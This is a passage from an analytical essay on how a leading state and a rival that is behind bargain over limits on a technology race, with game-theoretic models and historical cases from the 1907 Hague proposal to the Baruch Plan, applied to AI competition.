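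Both sides also have to be able to see the power they are bargaining over. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If rivals could see every such investment, they say, peace would hold, because no state would start one knowing that it would bring an attack.

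Technology might make some limits on power easier to trust. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with an added processor that could produce checkable claims about what the chip has done and will do. A state could then keep its chips and still bind itself not to use them in certain ways. They warn that existing commercial designs would probably not be secure enough, and that rival states might have to design the parts together or check each other's.

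### Paying a rival in power

A leader often has to give a follower something in return for restraint, and what it gives may itself be a source of power. Money, territory and technology are valuable in themselves and also help their owner win the next dispute. Few countries would give up economic growth to reassure a rival, as Chadefaux notes of China. He finds that when states are bargaining over the sources of power themselves, war can happen if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, because the rising side won't give up enough now to make the other feel safe later.

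Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied bargaining over territory. One state proposes a new border each year, and the other accepts it or fights. Fearon found that the second state doesn't fight at once, even though conceding land may invite more demands, provided that a little more land always brings only a little more power. The first state demands as much as it can without making it worthwhile for the second to fight.

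Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and the second state would lose as much from fighting as it would gain from holding the whole territory for two years. If a benefit next year is again worth 0.9 of the same benefit this year, the second state gives up 2% of the territory every year until it has none left. A more patient state would give up less each year.

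Concessions can stop before one side has lost everything. If extra land improves a state's chances in a war only modestly, the demands shrink and the border settles near an equal division, but if a small gain brings a large military advantage, the side that starts ahead usually takes over the other. A leading state considering sharing technology in return for limits should therefore ask how much each transfer would strengthen the follower. If transfers add a great deal of strength, the original terms may not last.

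Transferring something like a mountain pass can also make the receiver suddenly stronger. In Fearon's model, any such jump in strength can cause a war if both sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on how the model treats losses from war. If fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize, say a tenth, the jump has to raise the receiver's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points before it can cause a war.

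### When the two sides disagree about the clock

So far, both sides have known that the lead will last three years. Now suppose that the leader expects it to last ten years, while the follower expects to catch up in one. The leader wants at least 65% of the prize, and the follower will concede at most 58%, so they cannot agree on a deal, even though some deal would leave both better off, whichever of them is right.

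Only quite a large disagreement about how long the lead will last would prevent a deal. If the follower expects it to last three years, it will concede 63%. A leader that expects eight years would still accept slightly less than that, but one that expects nine would require more than 63%.

Fearon argues that rational states with the same information should not disagree for long, so a lasting disagreement must come from private information. The two sides could in principle compare their evidence, but talking is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because if talk alone could change the terms of a deal, each side would say whatever got it the best terms.

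Japan and Russia had this problem before they went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and saw no need for real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not have convinced the Russians of its chances without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

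That disagreement was about who would win a war, but a follower in a technology race faces a similar difficulty. To prove that it is only a year behind, it may have to show the leader its work, which the leader could then copy or try to obstruct.

The sides could instead agree on a test, with the leader getting 80% until the follower passes it and 50% afterwards. Each side would expect to do well because it trusts its own forecast. But the follower can pass the test only by continuing to advance, so the deal can't include a freeze, and both sides would keep paying for much of the race.

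In this example, the sides lose little by holding out and failing to agree, because the race itself is safe. If the lead really lasts three years, they race until the follower catches up, settle at parity, and lose 1.4 points each.

### A danger that both sides share

Racing could cause an accident that harms both sides. Suppose the expected damage to each is 10% of the prize a year, on top of the 5% that each already spends. With a three-year lead, the leader would now accept as little as 43% of the prize and the follower would concede as much as 73%, which makes the range of acceptable deals three times as wide as before.

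With a shared danger, disagreement about how long the lead will last no longer prevents a deal. A leader that expects a ten-year lead would accept as little as 55%, and a follower that expects a one-year lead would concede as much as 68%. The danger also gives the leader more reason to settle early, because it would lose about 4 points by waiting three years instead of 1.4.

The range of deals both sides would accept widens only as far as each side believes in the danger. If only the leader believes in it, the leader would accept 43%, but the follower would still concede no more than 63%. Splitting the difference then gives the leader 53%, down from 58%. Because the side that is more afraid gets a worse deal, both governments have a reason to play down their fears in public, which may make it harder for them to agree that a real danger exists.

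*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both race. If they think the harm would be large enough, each pauses whatever the other does.

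Between these extremes, the model has two other outcomes. In the first, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. In the second, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because the pause is its chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Its main conclusion depends on how governments rate the danger, which the model takes as given.

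### Bargaining before anyone leads

One could argue for starting talks even earlier, before anyone knows who will lead. If each side is equally likely to become the leader, each can expect half the prize on average, so an equal division suits both. Neither side has a lead to give up, and they don't have to agree on how long one would last. A cautious government might prefer such a deal to the gamble, because it removes the risk of ending up as the follower. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 may be an example. It banned nuclear weapons from orbit before either superpower had stationed any there, although it probably helped that neither expected them to be very useful.

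Whichever side later gets ahead will want to reopen an equal division. With a three-year lead, it can get 53% by racing, compared with 50% under the deal. An early agreement therefore has to prevent either side from gaining a lead, which means limiting capabilities when nobody is sure which ones will matter.

Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is hardest to stop when the two sides are nearly level, because a small sprint could then decide the contest. If both are close to a technology they know how to build, each has every reason to sprint. The case for early deals is much stronger when the technology is so distant that neither side knows whether anyone can build it, because in the model this uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. A state that is already ahead can't return to that stage, though it may still be there with technologies that neither side has started to build.

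## Which limits a rival that is behind will accept

In theory, a follower will sign any limit that leaves it better off than racing would. Governments seldom reveal which limits they would accept, so the best evidence is what they have refused and signed. Germany would not discuss a British proposal for arms limits in 1907, and the Soviet Union turned down an American proposal for a missile freeze in 1964. But in 1963 the Soviet Union signed a ban on most kinds of nuclear test, which the American defence secretary told the Senate would help the United States stay ahead.

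### Campbell-Bannerman's proposal of 1907

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, compared with four on most earlier battleships, and was faster than any of them. No other country had such a ship in service, and Germany had not yet started building one. Britain also had nearly fifty older battleships, while Germany had about twenty.

In March 1907 the British prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, argued in the Nation, a Liberal weekly, that the coming peace conference at The Hague should discuss limits on armaments. According to a summary in the Wairarapa Age, *The Views of Peacemakers* (1907), he pointed out that the powers had called the first Hague conference for this purpose, and that they now had fewer quarrels and more public support for peace. Britain had already trimmed its naval building plans, and it held back one large warship from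 the next year's programme until it knew what the conference would do.

Campbell-Bannerman expected people to object that such a proposal was odd coming from the country with the largest navy. He answered that the whole world recognised British sea power as "non-aggressive", so other naval powers would not see it as an obstacle to a halt or a truce. The Spectator (1907), a London weekly, quoted this passage in October and concluded that events had proved him completely wrong.

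The Te Aroha News' *Sir Campbell-Bannerman and Armament Limitation* (1907) reported that the German press was hostile from the start. By the end of April, according to another New Zealand newspaper in the archive Papers Past, Germans were accusing Campbell-Bannerman of plotting their country's ruin under the pretext of reducing arms. The chancellor, Prince Bülow, was more polite. He told the Reichstag that the British meant well, but that his government had looked for a formula for limiting armaments and found none (The Spectator, *News of the Week*, 1907). The conference settled for a resolution urging governments to resume the "serious study" of the question, which The New Age's *The Outlook* (1907) counted among the "futilities of the Hague".

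Some people in Britain had suggested that the powers could all cut their forces by the same proportion, such as half, so that none would become relatively weaker. The Spectator (1907) replied in June that this assumed every country was content with its existing relative strength, and Germany was not.

HMS Dreadnought gave Germany a further reason to refuse. The new type of ship made every older battleship less valuable, including Britain's fifty. Britain was ahead by only one ship of the new type, with several more under construction. A halt in 1907 would have preserved the British lead just as Germany had its best chance in years to reduce it. That chance was worth less than it looked, because after seven years of expensive building Germany still had fewer dreadnoughts than Britain when war began in 1914.

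Germany's refusal is limited evidence about what a rival that is behind will accept, because Britain never proposed a specific formula. Bülow refused to discuss limits, so nobody found out whether Germany would have agreed to, say, two ships for every three British ones.

### Johnson's missile freeze of 1964

On 21 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson sent a more definite offer to the disarmament conference in Geneva. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles, meaning long-range bombers and missiles and the weapons for shooting them down. *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (Johnson, 1964) lists this as one of five proposals, which also included a halt to producing material for bombs.

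The United States was far ahead and building quickly. In August 1963 Time's *Defense* counted 344 American intercontinental missiles, 144 missiles on submarines, and 710 B-52 and B-58 bombers. About a year after the freeze offer, Time's *Defense* (1965) reported more than 850 intercontinental missiles, more than 300 on submarines and more than 900 long-range bombers. American officials were vaguer in public about Soviet forces. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said only that the Soviet Union had "a fraction as many" intercontinental missiles and could send less than half as many bombers over North America. Later estimates suggest the Soviet Union had between 100 and 200 intercontinental missiles at the time of the offer.

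Soviet diplomats refused the freeze, complaining that it would still allow the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear-missile ships with multinational crews, and that it left out shorter-range missiles. In August, when the Americans explained what inspections they wanted, the Soviets called them excessive. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), in its official history of the Johnson years, concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, Moscow itself had objected that a freeze would lock it into inferiority.

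It is hard to tell how much each objection mattered. The Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted in private that something might be possible if the United States dropped its inspection demands, but he made no counterproposal. The United States had also not written its full terms in January, so Moscow could not have accepted them then. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions*, officials in Washington still disagreed in June about how to control launchers, whether to restrict research, which defensive systems to include, and whether inspectors needed aerial surveillance.

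In 1966 Johnson proposed the freeze again and also offered to explore large reductions, in his *Message to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee on Its Reconvening in Geneva* (American Presidency Project). This did not produce an agreement either. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so it had gained from refusing the freeze, at least in missiles.

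The Soviet Union agreed to strategic arms talks in 1968, as it was catching up with the United States. In *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a script for an American news broadcast, Downs (1968) argued that the Soviet general staff would never have approved the talks from a weaker position. This was a journalist's inference, and according to the U.S. State Department, Soviet leaders had also delayed talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle East.

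Better evidence comes from the 1980s, when the two governments swapped positions. In March 1982 President Ronald Reagan rejected a freeze because, he said, the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". He backed a resolution calling for reductions to equal levels, followed by a freeze. Two months later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, called for a freeze as soon as talks began. The American senators who wanted a freeze thought instead that the two sides were roughly equal.

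Each superpower therefore refused a freeze when its government believed it was behind. Soviet secrecy cannot explain both refusals. The dispute in Washington also shows that agreement to a freeze depends on who each government thinks is ahead, and either government may be wrong.

### Why Moscow accepted the test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three countries had been negotiating since 1958 over a ban that also covered underground tests, but they could not agree on inspection. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors.

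After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow two or three inspections a year. The Americans and British asked for seven, and neither side would move further. In the summer of 1962, the Americans and British had also proposed a ban that left out underground tests and needed no inspectors. Moscow rejected it at first, but in the summer of 1963 Khrushchev accepted that approach and withdrew his offer of inspections.

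McNamara made the military case for the treaty to the Senate on 13 August. He said the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and its superiority in missiles would grow "both absolutely and relatively" by 1966. The treaty would maintain American superiority, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. He also argued that it would prolong the American lead in technology by slowing Soviet progress, since the Soviet Union would have to test underground, where testing was harder and the United States had more experience.

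McNamara admitted that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs. In 1961 it had exploded a device of about 60 megatons (equal to 60 million tons of TNT), and he thought it could turn that device into a 100-megaton weapon. The treaty would stop the United States from developing a weapon that size. McNamara did not want one, because several smaller warheads could do more damage and were easier to protect from attack.

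Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told senators that the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence. He thought the treaty would hold back the United States, which he said needed atmospheric tests to develop its own system. McNamara replied that only two of the six main factors in missile defence required such tests, the warhead and the system's ability to work through the blackout that nuclear explosions cause. About the blackout, he said only that engineers could "design around the remaining uncertainties".

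The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were harder to persuade. They had repeatedly objected to a test ban without effective verification, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff reminded McNamara earlier in 1963. In August they supported the treaty despite its military "risks and disadvantages", a phrase from their joint statement in the Democrat and Chronicle's *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963). They asked for four safeguards:

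- an active programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists;
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting Soviet tests.

McNamara promised the senators that the government would maintain the laboratories and stay ready to test. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, still opposed the treaty because he doubted that the United States could or would keep its superiority under it, according to Time. A Senate debate speech preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) noted that all but one of the witnesses before the committee believed the United States was ahead. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, according to the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963).

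McNamara had said all this in public, and the Soviet government ratified the treaty anyway. At least four of its reasons to accept a test ban did not apply to a missile freeze.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty left the Soviet Union free to catch up. It could still build missiles and test new warheads underground. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A freeze on missiles would have stopped the Soviet programme while it was still small.

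The timing also suited Moscow. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961 and had just completed two years of large atmospheric tests, so it already had the results from its biggest bombs. The treaty made it harder for the Americans to match them. Each government could believe that the ban protected its own lead, which was in small and medium warheads for the Americans and in very large ones for the Soviets.

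Inspection was no longer a problem, because each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory. Inspectors may harm a follower more than a leader, since they can reveal how far behind the follower is. In 1964 the Soviet Union refused an inspected halt to the production of bomb material, arguing that inspection might reveal the size of its stockpile, which was much smaller than the American one.

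Finally, both countries shared the treaty's aims. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout over everyone, including the testing country's own people. Neither government wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and Moscow had recently stopped helping China build them. More than 90 other countries signed the treaty within weeks, although France and China refused.

These reasons all point the same way, so the treaty alone cannot show which was decisive. Events in 1964 suggest that inspection mattered a good deal. Moscow rejected the inspected halt, but in April Khrushchev joined the United States and Britain in announcing uninspected cuts in the production of bomb material. The American cuts included a 40 per cent reduction in uranium production over four years, on top of an earlier 25 per cent. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that the Soviet Union had kept its promise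 to stop building two large plutonium reactors. Moscow may have been more willing to agree without inspection partly because it could more easily break the promise.

### What a leader can offer instead of a bare freeze

A follower that would reject a freeze may accept an equal ceiling, and the leader can decide how much of its lead to give up by setting the ceiling higher or lower. In the earlier example of 100 units against 40, a ceiling of 100 let the follower catch up in three years instead of six. A ceiling of 120 would make that four years, and a ceiling of 140 would make it five. With a high ceiling, the leader gives up little of its lead and the follower still gets equal status, but both sides can keep building for longer.

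A rival that is behind would usually prefer a low ceiling. In September 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that each superpower keep only a limited number of missiles during the early stages of disarmament. In July 1963 senior American officials considered answering with cuts of 50 to 75 per cent in bombers and missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals*. McNamara objected that this would waste the West's nuclear superiority without substantially reducing the conventional forces in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

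His objection suggests that a leader could also compensate a follower by trading limits on one weapon for limits on another. Suppose one side has 100 missiles and 40 army divisions, and its rival has 40 missiles and 100 divisions. If both halve only their missiles, the missile gap falls from 60 to 30, but the rival stays 60 divisions ahead. If they halve their divisions too, both gaps fall to 30, so each side gives up part of its lead in return for a cut in the other's. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 partly because those two countries promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific.

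Such trades are difficult because the two sides have to agree on how many divisions a missile is worth. In July 1963 American officials disagreed even among themselves. McNamara preferred to start by cutting everything by 30 per cent. Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the arms control agency, replied that this might hurt the West more than the Soviet Union, which had larger reserves of conventional weapons. He also thought the West was not as far behind in conventional forces as people assumed, but McNamara and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs disagreed.

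At the same meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked what difference it would make if the Soviet Union withdrew ten divisions from East Germany. McNamara suggested building up NATO forces in response, since the withdrawal would make the allies think they could match the Soviet army. Rusk doubted that the allies would agree to a buildup at that point. But a Soviet official who had heard McNamara's answer would have had good reason not to withdraw anything without a written agreement.

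The superpowers also discussed destroying old bombers, American B-47s and Soviet Tu-16s, at 30 a month for two years, but reached no agreement. If each side had destroyed 30 a month, each would have scrapped 720 aircraft, the size of the whole B-47 fleet. Both types were becoming obsolete, so each side would have lost little and gained some practice in verification.

A leader can sometimes offer to give up a plan instead of a weapon it already has, and a rival may value that concession much more than the leader values the plan. The Soviet Union would not sign any agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons that allowed NATO's planned multilateral force, because it did not want West Germany to gain a share in nuclear weapons. In 1964 American officials were still trying to keep their own freeze proposal from blocking the force. Washington later let the plan drop, and the two governments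 completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

The same treaty used shared technology as compensation. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, in effect a freeze at zero. In return they received help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. This is the clearest case of followers accepting a permanent gap, but it is limited evidence because many of them had no plans to build a bomb, and India and Israel, which had stronger reasons to want one, did not sign. The United States had offered the Soviet Union a bargain that included shared technology in the Baruch Plan of 1946, without success.

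Sharing technology can also give away more than the leader intended. In 1964 American officials wanted to be sure the Soviet Union would not disguise weapons tests as peaceful explosions, such as blasts to dig canals. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, did not see how the two sides could check each other's peaceful explosions unless the United States revealed how its own devices worked.

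A leader has to concede least when it offers a limit on something the follower also fears, and it may not have to concede anything. In October 1963 both superpowers supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Moscow had earlier demanded that the United States give up its foreign bases in return, but it dropped the demand. The United States had no plans for such weapons. The drawback of limits that are easy to agree on is that they often leave out the weapons in which the leader is ahead. The test ban and the orbital ban did not slow the growth of either side's missile forces.

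### When a follower gains from limits

A follower may also welcome limits because they slow the leader, as people now argue about China and AI. A freeze does help the follower if the leader is pulling away, because the follower would fall further behind in a race. But if the gap is closing, a freeze takes away the follower's chance to catch up.

By this test, the Soviet Union had a reason to accept Johnson's freeze. The American missile force more than doubled between August 1963 and the start of 1965, and the freeze could have stopped much of that growth. But the United States stopped adding intercontinental missiles a few years later, while the Soviet Union continued. A Soviet planner might therefore have wanted the freeze when looking two years ahead but would have refused it when looking six years ahead. The Soviet refusal fits the longer view, although inspection and the multilateral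 force were also reasons to refuse.

A rival that is behind gains most from a limit that only the leader will obey. After 1963 the Soviet Union kept calling for a ban on all nuclear tests, but only one without inspections. The U.S. Joint Chiefs believed the Soviets could test secretly underground with little risk of being caught, and that such tests could shift the military balance. If they were right, such a ban would have slowed only the United States. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought any tests small enough to escape detection would probably be too small to matter.

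American officials also disagreed about which side a ban would slow even if both obeyed it. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) records a dispute over its July 1965 suggestion to ban underground tests large enough for instruments to usually identify without inspectors. The agency argued that the United States would keep its lead in small thermonuclear warheads under the treaty, whereas without it the Soviet Union could catch up by testing. The Joint Chiefs replied that the Soviet Union was already ahead in large weapons and could catch up in small ones through the small tests the treaty would still allow. McNamara supported the agency's proposal.

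Both sides in that argument were assessing the same treaty and the same Soviet programme, but they disagreed about what the Soviet Union could learn from small tests. Before offering a limit on testing, a leader needs to know which experiments the follower must still run to catch up, and whether the limit would prevent them. The leader may struggle to find this out, because the follower has good reason to hide what it has not yet learned.

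Both sides can gain from the same limit, so a follower's interest in one does not prove that it is a bad bargain for the leader. A leader may still be tempted to think so. McNamara came close in July 1963, when he said that the Soviet preference for cutting bombers and missiles first automatically made him question whether such cuts were in the American interest. He was right to ask. Yet five weeks later he was urging the Senate to approve a test ban that Moscow had already signed.

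## The American atomic monopoly and the order of concessions

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. Few leading states have had so clear a lead or offered to give up so much of it. The American government proposed to put atomic energy under international control and dispose of its bombs. The Soviet Union said it also wanted to abolish atomic weapons, but the talks failed. In public, the two governments argued mostly about which of them would have to make concessions first.

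### Stimson's case for an early offer

Five weeks after Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he guessed that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb. He thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners by then. He warned that if American diplomats kept negotiating on other matters with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb of their own. He admitted that an early approach might help them get one a little sooner.

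Over the summer Stimson gave up his hope of trading atomic information for political freedoms inside the Soviet Union. By September he believed that Soviet leaders would resent such a demand so much that it would make those freedoms less likely.

He suggested that the United States offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three countries promised never to use one without the others' agreement. The halt in work would have been a severe freeze for Moscow, which had no bombs. But the promise was a large American concession, because it would have given Stalin a veto over American use of the bomb.

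Stimson did not explain how anyone would know whether the Soviet Union had stopped work, or what would happen if it had not. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) consider his idea badly thought out for that reason.

Truman's cabinet discussed the memorandum on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945*, which contains the minutes, records more speakers agreeing with Stimson than objecting. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, asked whether the United States should give everything and receive nothing. He recalled "the sleep which set in after we scrapped our Navy", which had lasted until Japan attacked. Tom Clark, the attorney general, wanted to keep carrying a big stick. Three others preferred to wait, one of them for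 a six-month cooling-off period.

Stimson's main proposal was to stop making bombs, but much of the discussion was about whether to share secrets. Truman had to point out that he was considering exchanging only scientific knowledge and would withhold the industrial methods. The next day the New York Times reported that the cabinet had considered revealing the secret of the bomb to Russia, and attributed the idea to Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary (Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret* reprints the story). In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of congressmen opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries, according to a Department of Energy history on the website of OSTI, the department's technical information office.

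James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had meanwhile gone to a foreign ministers' conference in London, hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and conceded very little. Byrnes came home disappointed with the bomb as a bargaining tool, but no more willing to negotiate over it. In October, according to minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he argued that Washington did not yet know enough to discuss international cooperation. He also doubted that inspection could work. He told colleagues later that month that American representatives could hardly move around Romania and Bulgaria, and that he expected Russia to be worse.

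In November Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, the kind of large forum Stimson had warned against. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, drafted most of their declaration. He wanted countries to open their laboratories first, then exchange practical information and accept inspectors, and only then give up atomic weapons. Stalin agreed to the commission in December. Its terms of reference called for separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next, but did not define them.

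### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led a committee to work out an American position. A group of consultants around the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the report, which the committee finished in March 1946.

The central claim of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was that inspection alone would fail. A country that may legally run its own uranium mines and reactors can divert some of the material to weapons, so inspectors have to work out what it intends. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant in the world. It would then be a violation for anyone else to open such a mine or plant, whatever their motives, so inspectors would not have to judge them.

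The consultants in effect offered both sides an equal ceiling of zero atomic weapons, and tried to keep them roughly equal if the agreement broke down. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so if governments seized what was on their territory, no country would have all the facilities and rivals would start from similar positions.

The report's consultants hoped to make reactor fuel safe by "denaturing" it, or mixing in another form of the element so that it would not explode. Other scientists quickly called this impractical, and it has never worked well. The report also left open when the United States would stop making bombs and whether the Authority would destroy or keep the existing ones. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that this vagueness was deliberate, because some of the report's supporters wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted them kept.

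Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His version kept the Authority but returned much of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted a survey of the world's uranium and thorium as one of the first steps.

Baruch's most famous addition concerned punishment. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action against itself. He told the commission on 14 June 1946 that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", because a violation would leave little time for debate. In the speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. Once the Authority had built plants around the world,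 a country that seized one could make a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once an adequate system of control was working and the penalties were in place.

Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates began criticising the veto clause in private almost as soon as Baruch sat down. Acheson and Wallace both thought it pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whether or not the violator cast a veto in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which made it hard for him to trade away. He may have been firmest about a demand that had little strategic value.

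### Who is exposed at each stage

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946) started with a ban. Governments would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty coming into force. They would pass laws to punish violations within six months, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Committees under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, would handle control. Soviet negotiators held that no talks could be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce the other side.

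Each order looks reasonable from one capital and dangerous from the other. Suppose the agreement had broken down partway through.

Baruch's sequence put the survey of raw materials early, and that survey would have exposed almost only the Soviet Union. The United States would have learned how much uranium its rival had and where it was, while keeping its own bombs and factories. Wallace complained to Truman in July 1946 that Moscow could bargain only with American ignorance of its progress and its uranium, and that Washington was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately". Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were. American war planners were finding it very hard to choose targets in the Soviet Union, and an honest Soviet declaration would have given them a list of sites to attack.

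The Authority would then have taken over the mines and plants, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up its weapons programme. The United States would also have transferred its factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. But because they were on American soil, the American government could have taken them back within days if the plan had collapsed before the Authority had built anything elsewhere. It would also still have had its bombs, and Baruch had set no date for it to stop making more. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the plan allowed this to go on for so long.

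The United States would have been exposed only at the end, after disposing of its bombs and sharing its methods. It would then have had to rely on the Authority to notice in time if a plant was seized, and it would have faced the Soviet army without the weapon it was counting on to defend Western Europe. The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while the western powers had fewer than 800,000 soldiers in Western Europe outside Britain. Baruch acknowledged the problem when he said that a country giving up a winning weapon needs a guarantee against other weapons too, and perhaps "against war itself", but no atomic treaty could have provided such a guarantee.

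Gromyko's order shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to give up its bombs within three months, before anybody had looked for a secret Soviet programme. The immediate loss would have been smaller than it sounded, since the American stockpile was tiny and the people who had built it could have built another. But if the Soviet Union had cheated and the United States had not, the Americans might have discovered it only after the Soviet Union had taken the lead.

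A compromise would have needed smaller steps. Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, suggested one in November 1945. At a suitable moment, Truman could announce that the United States would make no more bombs and would store new uranium and plutonium as plain bars, which inspectors could later count. Groves and Bush told Byrnes that this would "merely" keep the material from going into bombs "without a period of preparation". The concession would have been visible and easy to reverse, but the ease of reversing it also meant that it would have reassured Moscow only a little.

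In principle the two sides could have proceeded in steps, with the Americans scrapping a tenth of their bombs each time inspectors finished a tenth of Soviet territory. A side that cheated would then have gained at most one step's advantage. But secrets can't be divided into equal steps the way bombs can. If the first tenth of the territory happened to contain the main Soviet reactor, Moscow would have given away most of what it was hiding at once, and could not have taken it back. The Americans also had a secret to protect, because scrapping a tenth of their bombs in front of witnesses would have shown how few they had.

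### How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

Washington's willingness to concede depended partly on how long it expected its atomic monopoly to last. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, a leader that expected to stay ahead for ten years held out for at least 65 per cent, while one that expected three years would settle for 53. American forecasts in the 1940s of how long the monopoly would last differed by more than seven years.

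| Forecast | Made in | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and James Conant, a fellow science adviser | September 1944 | Possibly by 1948 |
| Stimson | September 1945 | Between 1949 and 1965 |
| Scientists consulted by the government | October 1945 | Between 1950 and 1960 |
| Pincher, a military war plan | 1946 | Probably not before 1956 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

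The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Bush and Conant's forecast, made before anyone had a bomb, came closest to the actual date. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

Groves, among the most confident, had talked of a monopoly lasting up to twenty years, and as late as 1948 he wrote that comparing Soviet industry with American was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He believed that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and could not use poorer ore without a revolution in extraction. American analysts also assumed that Soviet engineers could not work on several parts of the problem at once. They had very little information about the Soviet programme, and some officials were so sure of the American lead that they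 opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet tests.

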